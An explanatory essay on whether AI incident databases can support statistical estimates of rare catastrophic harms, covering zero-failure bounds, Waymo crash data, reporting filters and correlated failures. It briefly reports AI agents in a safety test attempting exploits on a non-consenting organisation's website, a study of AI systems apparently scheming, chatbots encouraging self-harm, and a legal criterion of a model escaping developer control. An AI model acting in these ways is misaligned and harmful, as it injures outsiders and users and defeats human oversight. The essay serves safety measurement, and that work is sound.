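# Can AI incident databases support statistical inference about rare catastrophic harms?

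## What AI incident databases record and what statistical inference would need

An AI incident database records events in which an AI system contributed to harm or nearly did. The entries vary widely, and include a driverless bus hitting a stone wall, a fraud ring cloning voices, and a law firm filing a brief with invented citations. Engineers and regulators consult these databases to learn what has already gone wrong. A more ambitious, statistical use is to treat the recorded events as evidence of how often AI systems will cause a catastrophe and how bad it will be. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists one use of this kind, estimating risks for insurance policies.

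### Three public records

Sean McGregor started what became the AI Incident Database (AIID) as a spreadsheet in 2018, with aviation as his model. In the founding paper, *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020), he argued that air travel owes much of its safety to a shared archive of past accidents, while AI companies had no such archive and kept repeating each other's mistakes. For instance, a product manager planning a recommender system for children should be able to find the incident in which YouTube Kids recommended inappropriate content, and write requirements to prevent another. One well-described case is enough for that purpose, however many similar cases went unrecorded, so it would be unfair to fault the AIID for not being a census.

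McGregor also wrote that researchers had no way to show how the rate of incidents involving policing changes over time. As evidence of aviation's success, he cited an 81-fold fall in fatalities per passenger mile since 1970, a rate that requires a count of passenger miles as well as deaths.

The Responsible AI Collaborative, a non-profit that McGregor directs, now runs the AIID. Anyone may submit a document, and human editors review it. They distinguish reports, which are sources such as news articles or court filings, from incidents, which are the events themselves. Each incident gets a number and a short neutral summary, and any further article or lawsuit about the same event becomes another report under that number. According to the *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), before opening a new number, editors ask whether there is a specific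 event, an identifiable AI system, a causal role for that system, harm or credible near harm, and adequate evidence. One source is enough if it clearly supports the essentials.

Any count needs to distinguish reports from incidents. The title of McGregor (2026), *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, gives the number of reports as of that May. Incident numbers had then reached about 1,470, judging by the May to July batch listed in *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026), so there were roughly four reports per incident. In mid-November 2026, the newest entry on the front page of the AI Incident Database was Incident 1828. This serial number slightly overstates the total if editors have merged duplicates and retired their numbers.

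The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has a much larger collection, compiled by software. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a commercial news platform processes more than 150,000 articles a day and clusters those that cover the same event. About 1,000 clusters a day concern AI. A small language model discards the ones that look irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then classify each article separately, and the event takes the majority label. For example, an event first labelled an incident becomes a hazard if two of its three articles are classified as hazards. The pipeline gathers articles for four days, and the OECD says that articles published later are likely to be recorded as a separate event. The same document gives the yield as around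 10 entries a day in one place and 30 in another. In early December 2026, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* showed about 19,565 entries, including both incidents and hazards.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a language-model pipeline to assign a type of risk, a cause and a severity score to 1,600 incidents from the AIID. It contains no events of its own, so adding its total to the AIID's would count the same events twice. The OECD's collection is not independent of the AIID either, because both rely largely on news coverage and a widely reported event will probably appear in each.

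### Incidents, hazards, near misses and catastrophes

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* found no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July 2025, and the two main collections still use different criteria for what counts as one.

The AIID defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment "where an AI system is implicated". Its editors do not rule on whether the allegation is true. A system is implicated if the harm probably would not have happened in much the same way without it. The OECD's definition requires actual harm, which may be injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment, but its pipeline also accepts claims of harm. One entry from December 2026 concerns the Dutch data company Icecat, which is suing OpenAI for €155 million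 over the use of its product database. The OECD monitor labels this an incident, although no court has ruled.

The definitions differ most over events that did no harm. A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. The AIID's editors count a near miss as an incident only if something outside the system prevented the harm. A robot that moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power qualifies, but Atherton and McGregor explain that a robot that detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down usually does not, because its built-in safeguard worked. This is a sensible editorial rule, but it excludes cases in which safeguards worked, and without those nobody can calculate how often safeguards fail. The AIID lists risks not tied to an event, such as a paper's finding that altered street signs can fool an image classifier, separately as "issues".

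The OECD puts near misses under "hazards", a very wide category of events that could plausibly lead to an incident. In the first days of December 2026, it included an AI-driven cyberattack on two Greek ministries that defenders stopped before it did damage, Elon Musk's remarks that AI could drive humanity extinct, and a Swiss regulator's warning about cyber risk to banks. Only the cyberattack was a near miss, so the hazard count can't be read as a count of near misses.

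Even with a fixed definition, the sources may not show whether an event caused harm or was a near miss. In an early classification of 100 incidents on the AI Incident Database, 41 had caused harm, 15 were near misses and 44 were unclear. The term "incident" can also cause confusion because it has a different meaning in aviation. An aviation accident involves substantial damage or loss of life, while an incident is an event that raises the risk of an accident, such as a small cockpit fire that the crew quickly puts out. An aviation incident is therefore close to what AI researchers call a near miss.

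Counting catastrophes requires a numerical threshold, such as the one in California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which applies to developers of the most capable general-purpose models. The act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, from a single incident. The model must also contribute in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; by committing a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or by escaping the control of its developer or user.

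The figures are clear, but applying them to a database takes further decisions. The OECD's collection includes Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement over pirated books in its training data, which exceeds $1 billion but is unlikely to be the kind of loss the legislators had in mind. The phrase "a single incident" is even harder to apply. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) discusses the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a discriminatory algorithm helped the authorities to accuse families wrongly of tax fraud. Many children went into foster care. Nobody can say exactly when the event began or ended, and editors could reasonably record it as one incident, which might count as a catastrophe, or as a separate incident for each family, none of which would.

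### Rate, exposure and severity in one example

Suppose a company's delivery robots make 2 million trips in a year and cause four accidents. The trips are the exposure, which *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) defines as the opportunity for harm to occur. Dividing accidents by exposure gives an incident rate of 2 per million trips.

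A more dangerous fleet could have had only four accidents by luck. If the true rate were 4.6 per million trips, the company should expect about nine accidents in 2 million trips, and it would see four or fewer only about 5% of the time. So 4.6 per million is the 95% upper bound, the highest rate still compatible with the observations at that level of confidence. The calculation assumes that accidents happen independently and at a constant rate. Using the bound to predict next year's accidents also assumes stationarity, meaning that the rate will stay the same next year too.

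Severity is separate from the accident rate. Suppose the four accidents cost $200, $500, $900 and $40,000. The average loss is $10,400, and the largest accident accounts for 96% of the total. A fifth accident costing $4 million would raise the rate from 2 to 2.5 per million but multiply the average loss by almost 80. The part of the loss distribution that contains such extreme events is called the severity tail.

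An outsider with a database sees less than the company does. If the press picks up half of the accidents, two entries appear. In general,

recorded incidents = incident rate × exposure × reporting probability,

where the reporting probability is the chance that an event which happened ends up in the record. The same two entries could come from a fleet that makes ten times as many trips at a tenth of the rate. They could equally come from a fleet ten times as dangerous whose accidents reach the press one time in twenty. Mengesha and colleagues make the same point about real incident counts, which mix all three factors together.

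An entry in a real database also need not correspond to one harm. In November 2026, the AIID's front page showed the Japanese bus that struck a wall without injuring anyone and a Taiwanese romance scam with more than 20,000 alleged victims, each under a single incident number. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AIID for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found two matching entries for 2024, with one case each, and 12 for 2025. They attributed between 10,014 and 110,025 cases to those 12, because a few entries were composite accounts, including one based on an OpenAI statement about its users at large. Recorded harm therefore rose sixfold from 2024 to 2025 when measured in entries, and at least five-thousandfold when measured in cases.

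### Four questions and the data they need

The easiest thing to learn from an incident database is whether a kind of harm can happen, because that takes only one well-documented case and no denominator. In Incident 1828, for example, AI agents in a safety test run by the firm Trajectory Labs attempted exploits on the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation that had not agreed to the first of these events. The case shows that a safety test can affect outsiders.

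For catastrophes, it is more often unclear whether AI was responsible. Incident 3 covers the two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, each of which killed more than 150 people, so on deaths alone the AIID already contains events above California's threshold. But it is debatable whether the aircraft's flight-control software counts as AI, and McGregor noted disagreement over how far technology or human factors were to blame. Incident 1492 concerns a deadly American strike on an Iranian primary school, and its title describes the targeting system only as "purportedly" AI-enabled and "reportedly" implicated. Finding no records is even weaker evidence. Atherton and McGregor warn that it does not show that a sector or country has had no incidents.

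Determining whether a harm is becoming more common requires counts from at least two periods, made under the same definitions and sorted by when the events happened. The date an incident was added can be years later. For example, the incidents that the AIID's editors added between May and July 2026 include a wrongful arrest from 2021. The change in exposure is also needed. Booth (2026) reported in TIME that AI incidents rose 50% year over year from 2022 to 2024, based on the AIID's figures. If the use of AI doubled in one of those years while the press stayed equally attentive, a 50% rise in incidents would mean that the rate of incidents per use fell by a quarter. The OECD points out that incidents have declined as a share of all AI news, but this does not show whether the rate fell, because the share is relative to news coverage rather than use.

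Unlike a level, a trend can be estimated without knowing the reporting probability, as long as that probability stays constant. Dividing the growth in recorded incidents by the growth in exposure cancels it out. Mengesha and colleagues build their method on this. They call a harm "escalating" when harm per unit of exposure is rising and exposure is not shrinking, and "mitigating" when exposure grows but harm per unit does not. McGregor's slides illustrate the second pattern with driverless cars, which are becoming more common while each mile gets safer. Where the data cannot separate the trends, they call the harm "unclassifiable". The method fails if reporting habits change between the two periods being compared, and there are good reasons to think they do.

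Estimating how often a harm happens is more demanding, because the unknown quantities do not cancel out. An analyst needs the number of events, the exposure of the same population over the same period, and either a complete record or a good estimate of how incomplete it is. The system must also stay the same long enough for its past to be informative, and Atherton and McGregor caution against assuming that a product named in 2022 is technically identical to one with the same name in 2026. For vehicles, crash filings and mileage can come close to meeting these conditions, but for most other AI systems nobody outside the company knows how many conversations or decisions there were. Mengesha and colleagues recommend giving no estimate when the plausible range spans more than two orders of magnitude. They argue that a public database does supply a hard lower bound on harm, since the true total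 cannot be smaller than the recorded one. But a safety case has to show that the rate of harm lies below some value, and a lower bound on the number of harms cannot show that.

Estimating how large the largest events will be requires another kind of data: the size of each harm, in a unit such as deaths or dollars, for every event above some minimum, not just the newsworthy ones. A score from 1 to 5, like the MIT tracker's, ranks events but doesn't measure how much worse one is than another. Even with perfect measurements, estimates for events larger than any so far depend on an assumption about the shape of the distribution's tail.

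The rate of catastrophes equals the incident rate multiplied by the share of incidents that exceed the threshold, so estimating it requires both the frequency and the tail. For the delivery robots, at 2 accidents per million trips, a catastrophe would occur every 50 million trips if one accident in 100 exceeded the threshold, and every 5 billion if one in 10,000 did. Four accidents, the worst of which cost $40,000, provide almost no evidence about which share is correct.

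## How much failure-free experience it takes to bound a rare failure rate

For most kinds of AI catastrophe, the record contains no undisputed events, so an analyst has no event count to divide by the exposure. An empty record is still evidence against a high failure rate, because a system that failed often would probably have failed by now. This evidence is stronger when the record covers more experience.

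### The zero-failure bound

Suppose failures happen independently and at a constant rate λ per trial, where a trial can be a mile, a conversation or a year. Under the Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare events, the probability of seeing no failure in n trials is

P(no failures) = e^(−λn).

The higher the rate, the less likely a clean record becomes. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that likelihood has dropped to 5%:

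e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

So after 300 trials without a failure, the rate could still be as high as 1 in 100. Each failure raises the bound, to about 4.7/n after one and 6.3/n after two. After four it is about 9.2/n, which gives the figure of 4.6 per million for the delivery robots' 2 million trips.

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so general-purpose chatbots have been in mass use for about four years. Suppose that in this time no such model caused an event above California's threshold (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage). The upper bound is then 3/4, or 0.75 catastrophes a year, because even at that rate, one every 16 months on average, there would be a 5% chance of four years without one. Lowering the bound to 1% a year would take about 300 years without a catastrophe.

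The rate could be far below 0.75. Even if it were one in a million years, the record so far would look the same. Also, 95% confidence does not mean a 95% probability that the rate is below the bound. Assigning that probability requires some view of which rates were plausible before seeing the record.

Software engineers faced this problem long before driverless cars. In 1993, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini showed that if all failure rates seem equally plausible beforehand, a program that has run for some time without failing has only a 50% chance of running that long again without failing. By that reasoning, four years without a failure would give a 50% chance of four more. The same year, Ricky Butler and George Finelli argued that testing could not establish the reliability that life-critical software needs. Aircraft makers aim for around one catastrophic failure per billion hours of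 flight. By the formula above, confirming that rate would take 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years on a single machine.

### Counting uses instead of years

A developer might reply that the rate should be measured per use instead of per year, since people have used its system so many times. If there were a trillion uses over the four years and none was catastrophic, the upper bound would be 3 per trillion uses, which sounds far more reassuring than 0.75 a year.

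But the expected number of catastrophes is the risk per use times the number of uses. At a steady 250 billion uses a year, a rate of 3 per trillion comes to 0.75 catastrophes a year, the same as before. Counting in smaller units lowers the bound per unit but raises the number of units by the same factor.

If use is growing, the upper bound on catastrophes in the coming year is higher. Suppose the same trillion uses came from four years of a service whose use doubled every year. The next year would bring about 1.07 trillion uses, and the upper bound for that year would be 3.2 catastrophes.

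The right unit for measuring experience depends on how the harm comes about. Collisions plausibly rise with miles driven. A catastrophe that requires a capable terrorist group may depend more on how many such groups there are than on how many people ask a chatbot for instructions, and a dangerous flaw introduced in training may depend on how many models developers release. A trillion harmless conversations could therefore amount to very little experience relevant to either.

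### The distance needed to compare cars with people

Driving is a favourable case for this kind of inference, because miles are easy to count and human drivers provide a benchmark. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in the United States. A driverless fleet would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. That distance is 3 divided by the human rate, so human drivers would cause about three deaths over it. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover it.

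This is the minimum, because it assumes a perfect record and shows only that the cars are no worse than people. To show that they are better, the required distance is

n = λ_AV × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (λ_human − λ_AV))²,

where λ_AV is the true death rate of the driverless cars and λ_human that of human drivers. The 1.645 limits the chance of a false claim of improvement to 5%, and the 0.842 provides an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The gap between the two rates is squared and sits in the denominator, so small improvements are very expensive to prove. Cars that were 20% safer than people would need about 11 billion miles to show it. At 5% safer they would need 215 billion, which would take the fleet of 100 nearly 10,000 years. Merely estimating the death rate to within 20% requires about 96 deaths, and so 8.8 billion miles.

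The human death rate used as a benchmark also changes over time. Kalra and Paddock point out that it had fallen from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994, so a fleet that spent decades gathering evidence would be compared with an outdated rate. They conclude that test driving alone cannot demonstrate safety, and recommend adding other methods such as accelerated testing and simulation.

More common harms are much easier to bound, so evidence about minor harm becomes available long before evidence about deaths. Drivers had 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, and a fleet could show that it was no worse by driving 3.9 million miles without an injury.

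### What Waymo's record establishes

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has since driven about as far as that minimum. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five American cities through June 2026, and it compares its crashes with those of human drivers on similar streets in the same places.

The evidence on injuries is strong. Waymo's cars had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. The published figures imply about 183 such crashes, where human drivers would have had over 1,000, and that difference is far too large to be due to chance. Waymo raised the human figure to account for the 32% of injury crashes that are not reported to police, but the reduction would still be about 74% without that adjustment.

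Waymo's vehicles had about three crashes with a serious injury or a death where human drivers would have had 58, a 95% reduction. Although the count is small, the 95% upper bound on the rate is only 0.029 per million miles, about a seventh of the human rate. A few cases may be missing because Waymo had not obtained the police report, but doubling the count to six would still leave the bound at about a fifth of the human rate.

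Outside researchers have reached a similar result with less data. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, examined 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind reported to police than human drivers did, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The institute could not calculate rates for other companies because federal and Californian rules require them to report crashes but not mileage, and only Waymo publishes its miles.

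Waymo had no serious crashes in Los Angeles, Austin or Atlanta, so it lists a 100% reduction for each city. The strength of this evidence depends on how much Waymo drove there.

| City | Driverless miles | Serious crashes | Upper bound (95%) per million miles | Human rate per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0 | 0.045 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
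| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0 | 0.35 | 0.22 |

The bound is less than a third of the human rate in Los Angeles and only just below it in Austin. In Atlanta the bound is above the human rate, since human drivers would be expected to have about two serious crashes over the same distance, with a 15% chance of none. The "100%" for Atlanta is therefore compatible with the cars being no safer than human drivers.

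For deaths, however, even a perfect record over Waymo's distance would have fallen slightly short of Kalra and Paddock's minimum, because human drivers would have caused about three deaths over that distance at the 2013 national rate. *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars were in two fatal crashes in their first 127 million miles, though not directly responsible for either. In one of them, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo that was turning into a car park and fell into the path of another car, according to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026).

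Matthew Raifman, a road-safety researcher at Berkeley, told Zipper that two deaths in 127 million miles is a higher rate than the American average of one per 80 million. The calculation is correct but almost uninformative, because two deaths over that distance are compatible with any rate from one per 520 million miles to one per 18 million. The two rates are also measured differently. A Waymo death counts whenever one of the company's cars is in the crash, while the national rate divides deaths by the miles of every vehicle on the road, including both cars in a two-car collision. This difference makes Waymo look worse than it is. Raifman agreed that the mileage is too small for a clear conclusion, and Waymo gives the same reason for not reporting deaths separately.

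With two deaths, a fleet needs about 580 million miles before the upper bound on its death rate falls to the human rate. A fleet that prevented four in five deaths would have about an 87% chance of reaching that mileage with no more than two deaths, so a large improvement takes far fewer miles to demonstrate than a 20% improvement, which needs 11 billion. Waymo has already reached that limit of two deaths. Phil Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon, has estimated that a clear comparison will need around 2 billion miles.

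Much of the public argument comes from mixing up these outcomes. *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers*, published in The Argument, relies on a rate of serious injury about a tenth of the human one, whereas Zipper's doubts are strongest about deaths, so both can be right. A study from Hunter College and the advocacy group Open Plans reached the opposite conclusion on serious harm, putting Waymo's rate of crashes with a death or serious injury at 1.5 times that of New York's ride-hail drivers. But the newsletter Changing Lanes found that a single incident made up a third of the evidence against Waymo. If there were three incidents in all, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 4.

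### Starting from something other than ignorance

The calculations so far use only the driving record. But before a car goes on the road, engineers inspect its design, run simulations and test the brakes. If that work is good, fewer miles should be enough.

Bayesian inference can take this into account by starting from a prior, a probability for each possible failure rate before the test, and updating it on the results. With few or no failures, however, the answer depends heavily on the prior, and an engineer who has to specify a whole prior will probably build in unjustified assumptions. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) proposes a cautious version called conservative Bayesian inference. The engineer states only one belief, such as "I am 90% confident that these cars are 100 times safer than human drivers", and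 the method uses the prior consistent with that belief that gives the least favourable answer.

For a record without deaths, the least favourable prior is simple. If the cars meet the goal, they only just meet it, with a death rate ε of 0.0109 per 100 million miles. If they miss it, they are only just worse than people, whose rate p is 1.09, because cars like that are the hardest to expose by driving. Every death-free mile favours the first possibility slightly, and n of them multiply its odds by e^((p−ε)n). Reaching 95% confidence means reaching odds of 19 to 1, so the distance needed is

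n = ln(19 / prior odds) / (p − ε).

A prior of 90% means odds of 9 to 1, which only have to grow by a factor of about 2.1. That takes 69 million death-free miles, a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. With a prior of 10%, the odds start at 1 to 9 and have to grow 171-fold, which takes 476 million miles. A prior of 50% requires 273 million, so the conservative and classical methods almost agree when the engineer thinks the claim is as likely to be true as false.

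The reduction in required miles comes entirely from an extraordinary prior claim. An engineer who is 90% sure, before any road testing, that a car is 100 times safer than a person already nearly believes the conclusion, and one who is 95% sure would need no miles at all. Under this method, no amount of death-free driving can show that the cars are better than the goal, ε, unless the engineer already has some reason to believe in a rate below it.

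With the same method and the same 90% prior, one death raises the distance needed to show that the cars match human drivers from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. Much of the increase arises because Zhao and colleagues allow for cars so safe that they cause only one death per quadrillion miles. The least favourable prior now puts the engineer's 90% at that rate, where a death is almost impossible, so a single death is strong evidence against the optimistic view. If the best possible cars could only just meet the goal, the required distance would be about 500 million miles.

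Zhao and colleagues suggest that a justified 90% could come from a simple safety subsystem, separate from the machine learning, that brings the car to a safe stop and that engineers can verify by conventional methods. This is sensible, but stopping isn't always safe. Understanding AI reviewed 78 serious Waymo crashes and found that other drivers had caused most of them. When Waymo's cars did make mistakes, they had usually stopped in the wrong place. In October 2025, a Waymo car that was not qualified for freeways drove onto one by mistake and stopped in a traffic lane. A driver swerving around it hit a pickup truck, which fell more than 15 feet onto the road below.

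It is hard to think of a safe action for a general-purpose language model that is even as broadly useful as stopping is for a car. Zhao and colleagues, including Lorenzo Strigini, say that supporting strong enough priors is an unsolved problem. Their method still clearly improves on the classical calculation, because it requires people to state how much they are assuming.

### When the system changes

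All these calculations assume that the failure rate stays constant, but AI developers replace their systems often. A company that replaces its model every six months gets at most six months of experience with each one. Six months without a catastrophe gives an upper bound of 6 catastrophes a year.

To use the record of earlier versions, the company has to argue that the new version is no more dangerous. That argument may be good, but it does not come from the record. Koopman told Zipper that robotaxi companies should "reset the odometer" after major updates, because a bad update could make a safe car dangerous overnight. In December 2025, Waymo issued a recall because its cars were driving past stopped school buses, and the engineer Missy Cummings suggested that a faulty update might be to blame. Waymo declined to address that possibility directly, but said that every major update goes through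 rigorous testing.

Waymo pools the miles from all its software versions because splitting them would leave too few for a statistical comparison. More than half of the 271 million miles come from the nine months after September 2025, when the total was 127 million. Counting only those later miles would leave about 144 million, which is still plenty for injuries but only half the minimum for deaths. Pooling is reasonable for judging whether Waymo's service has been safer than human driving so far, but it provides much weaker evidence about next month's software.

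Statisticians can try to model the improvement instead of assuming a constant rate. Zhao and colleagues fitted several such models to 528 occasions over 51 months when Waymo's test cars handed control back to a human driver. The best-performing models estimated that the typical distance to the next handover was 7,000 to 8,000 miles. With hundreds of events, the researchers could check the forecasts and correct their bias. They warn against using these models for rare catastrophic failures, since an update could sharply raise the failure rate and the model's estimates would not reflect the increase until the next failure.

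A system's risks can change with its surroundings, even if the system stays the same. Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets because the company has driven too few freeway miles to include. Moving more of its service onto freeways would expose the same software to higher-speed crashes, with which it has little experience. A chatbot's risks can also change when users connect it to their email or find a new way around its safeguards.

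### When copies fail together

The Poisson model also assumes that failures are independent. Two human drivers are unlikely to make the same mistake at the same moment, but thousands of cars running the same software may. Zipper describes how many Waymos froze and blocked major intersections when a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco in December 2025. Understanding AI reports that in April 2026 robotaxis from the Chinese service Apollo Go stopped all over Wuhan, some on freeways, apparently causing several crashes.

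Millions of ordinary miles provide little evidence about how a fleet will behave in a blackout, because the number of relevant trials is closer to the number of blackouts than to the number of miles. Copies of a language model have the same problem, since a prompt that defeats one copy's safeguards will probably work on the others.

Survey statisticians have a formula for the number of independent observations that a clustered sample is worth. If n uses fall into groups of m similar uses, the effective sample size is

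n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between outcomes in the same group. It is 0 if failures are independent and 1 if every use in a group succeeds or fails together.

A million failure-free uses might consist of 1,000 kinds of situation that each came up 1,000 times. With ρ = 0, the effective sample size is a million and the upper bound is 3 failures per million uses. With ρ = 1, each situation counts as only one trial, so the effective sample size is 1,000 and the bound is 3,000 per million. A ρ of 0.1 reduces the effective sample size to about 9,900 and raises the bound a hundredfold, to about 300 per million. More uses in the same situations would barely lower that bound, because at this correlation each situation can never count as more than ten independent trials. Even a billion uses would count as only about 10,000.

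These figures are rough, because the formula describes the precision of an average and is only a guide when the count is zero. A more serious problem is that a record without failures contains no information about ρ, because failures have to occur before anyone can tell whether they cluster. Butler and Finelli made a related point about aircraft software in 1993. Engineers had hoped to make it extremely reliable by running several separately written programs side by side, assuming that the programs would rarely fail at once. No practical amount of testing could confirm that assumption at the failure rates that aircraft require.

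Clustering also affects how bad the worst event is. If each of 1,000 robotaxis in a city stalls once a year at a random moment, there are about three stalls a day, which cause little disruption. If all 1,000 stall in the same minute once a year, the rate per car is the same, but the stalls could block ambulances across the city. A threshold for catastrophe applies to a single event, so an analyst who assumes independence can get the average failure rate right and still greatly underestimate the chance of crossing that threshold.

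## How reporting filters distort incident counts

The upper bounds in the previous section hold only if every failure is recorded. A company that counts its own crashes can come close to that, but a public database can't, because its editors usually learn of an event only after other people have noticed, understood and written about it.

### From harm to database entry

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters between a harm and a database entry. One of their examples is a credit-scoring model that penalises people from certain postcodes in a non-English-speaking country.

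If a bank's AI model unfairly rejects applicants across a district, the harm enters an incident database only if it passes several filters. Someone first has to detect it, but each applicant sees only their own rejection, not the pattern across the district. Someone then has to attribute the harm to AI, and the bank may never say that a model made the decisions. A record has to exist and survive, so the evidence is lost if the bank deletes its old scores when it replaces the model. Someone with the record must disclose it to a journalist, a court or a regulator. The database then has to capture the resulting story, which may run only in a local newspaper. Finally, the database's editors have to consider the harm in scope, and they may decide that a long-running pattern without a specific event isn't an incident.

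The reporting probability is the product of six pass rates, where each rate is the share of events reaching a filter that pass it. Modest losses at each filter therefore compound. If 80% of events pass each filter, 26% reach the database. At 70% per filter, 12% do, and at 50%, less than 2% do. Changes in the pass rates can also produce a false trend. If every rate rose from 80% to 90%, the number of entries would double with no change in the number of harms.

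The share of incidents lost to reporting filters also differs between kinds of harm. The pass rates below are invented, but the contrast between them follows Mengesha and colleagues' account of which events databases tend to include.

| Filter | Fatal robotaxi crash | Biased credit refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 99% | 20% |
| Attribution to AI | 98% | 30% |
| Recording | 99% | 70% |
| Disclosure | 97% | 10% |
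| Capture by the database | 97% | 30% |
| Scope | 99% | 80% |
| **Reporting probability** | **89%** | **0.1%** |

With these rates, 10 crashes and 10,000 unfair refusals would produce nine or ten entries each, and the two harms would look equally common.

Real pass rates are hard to find, but fraud data give a rough idea. Mengesha and colleagues cite research, based on surveys from 2005 to 2017, which found that about 4.8% of American victims of mass-market fraud complained to a government body or the Better Business Bureau. In 2025 the FBI received about 73,000 complaints of investment fraud, of which some 4,400 mentioned AI. Around 62,000 concerned a type of cryptocurrency scam that the FBI associates with AI-generated media. If AI played a part in all of those scams, about one complaint in 14 mentioned it, and at a 4.8% complaint rate only about one victim in 300 would both complain and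 mention AI. That estimate is probably too low, because people who lose their savings are more likely to complain than people who lose $50, and some of the scams surely involved no AI. The AIID had 21 entries on deepfake investment scams for the same year.

Companies seldom fill the gap with their own disclosures. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,901 incidents with the American securities filings of the companies involved and found that the companies had reported the incident in only 33 cases. Securities law requires companies to disclose what matters to investors, so a low figure is unsurprising. But the AIID has also collected official responses from developers and deployers since 2023, and *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) reports that only 5.8% of new incidents have one.

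Users report incidents unevenly. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) uses posts on X to find cases of AI systems apparently scheming, but it notes that many users don't bother to post, some don't recognise the behaviour as noteworthy, and professional developers may be bound by confidentiality. The study concludes that nobody can determine how many cases are missed without the AI companies' internal monitoring data.

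Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, found that four named individuals had submitted about half of the AIID's 657 incidents as of May 2024. According to Mengesha and colleagues, most contributors submit articles they happen to read. A change in one volunteer's free time could therefore change the annual count.

### Why a count alone cannot show a rate

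As with the delivery robots, the expected number of entries is the incident rate times the exposure times the reporting probability. Suppose a chatbot causes 2 harms per million conversations, people hold 500 million conversations a year, and 1% of the harms reach a database. Doubling any of the three numbers has the same effect on the count:

| | Harms per million | Conversations | Reporting probability | Actual harms | Expected entries |
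|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2 | 500 million | 1% | 1,000 | 10 |
| More dangerous system | 4 | 500 million | 1% | 2,000 | 20 |
| More use | 2 | 1 billion | 1% | 2,000 | 20 |
| More reporting | 2 | 500 million | 2% | 1,000 | 20 |

Collecting more counts does not solve this. If harms follow a Poisson distribution and each has the same independent chance of entering the database, the number of entries also follows a Poisson distribution, with a mean equal to the product of the three factors. The likelihood of any series of counts depends only on that product, so explanations that give the same product fit the data equally well, however long the series.

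An analyst who knows the exposure can still estimate a trend if the reporting probability is stable, but it probably isn't. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for AI insurance, describes two opposite effects on reporting to the AIID. Public attention to AI brings in more reports, and it tends to grow along with use. But as AI becomes routine, journalists lose interest in individual failures. The proposal suggests that growing under-reporting probably heavily outweighs the effect of attention. If so, a flat count could conceal a rising number of harms.

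Late reports especially distort the counts for the most recent years. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a mean reporting delay of 170 days for driverless-car incidents in the AIID. If delays follow an exponential distribution with that mean, only about 59% of the incidents that will eventually enter the database do so by the end of the year in which they happen. The latest year then looks safer than it was, and figures for past years in Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* keep changing.

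These problems limit what we can conclude from a forecast of the count. One published forecast fits a Poisson regression to the AIID's annual totals, assuming that the expected count grows by a constant percentage each year and that this percentage changed around 2021. It adjusts for the incomplete latest year and projects 6 to 11 times as many incidents a year by 2030. In a test on 2022 to 2024, the model was much more accurate than a simple extrapolation in 2024, when the count surged, but it was not more accurate in every year.

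Such a test shows how well the model predicts entries. The growth rate it estimates is roughly the sum of the growth rates of danger per use, use and reporting, and the model can't separate them. A sixfold rise could come from three times as much use and twice as much reporting, with no change in danger per use. The prediction interval doesn't include this uncertainty, since it describes only how far the future count may stray from the curve. The forecast would help the AIID plan how many editors to hire, but an insurer who read it as a forecast of harm would be assuming that the reporting probability stays constant until 2030.

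### The chatbot self-harm case

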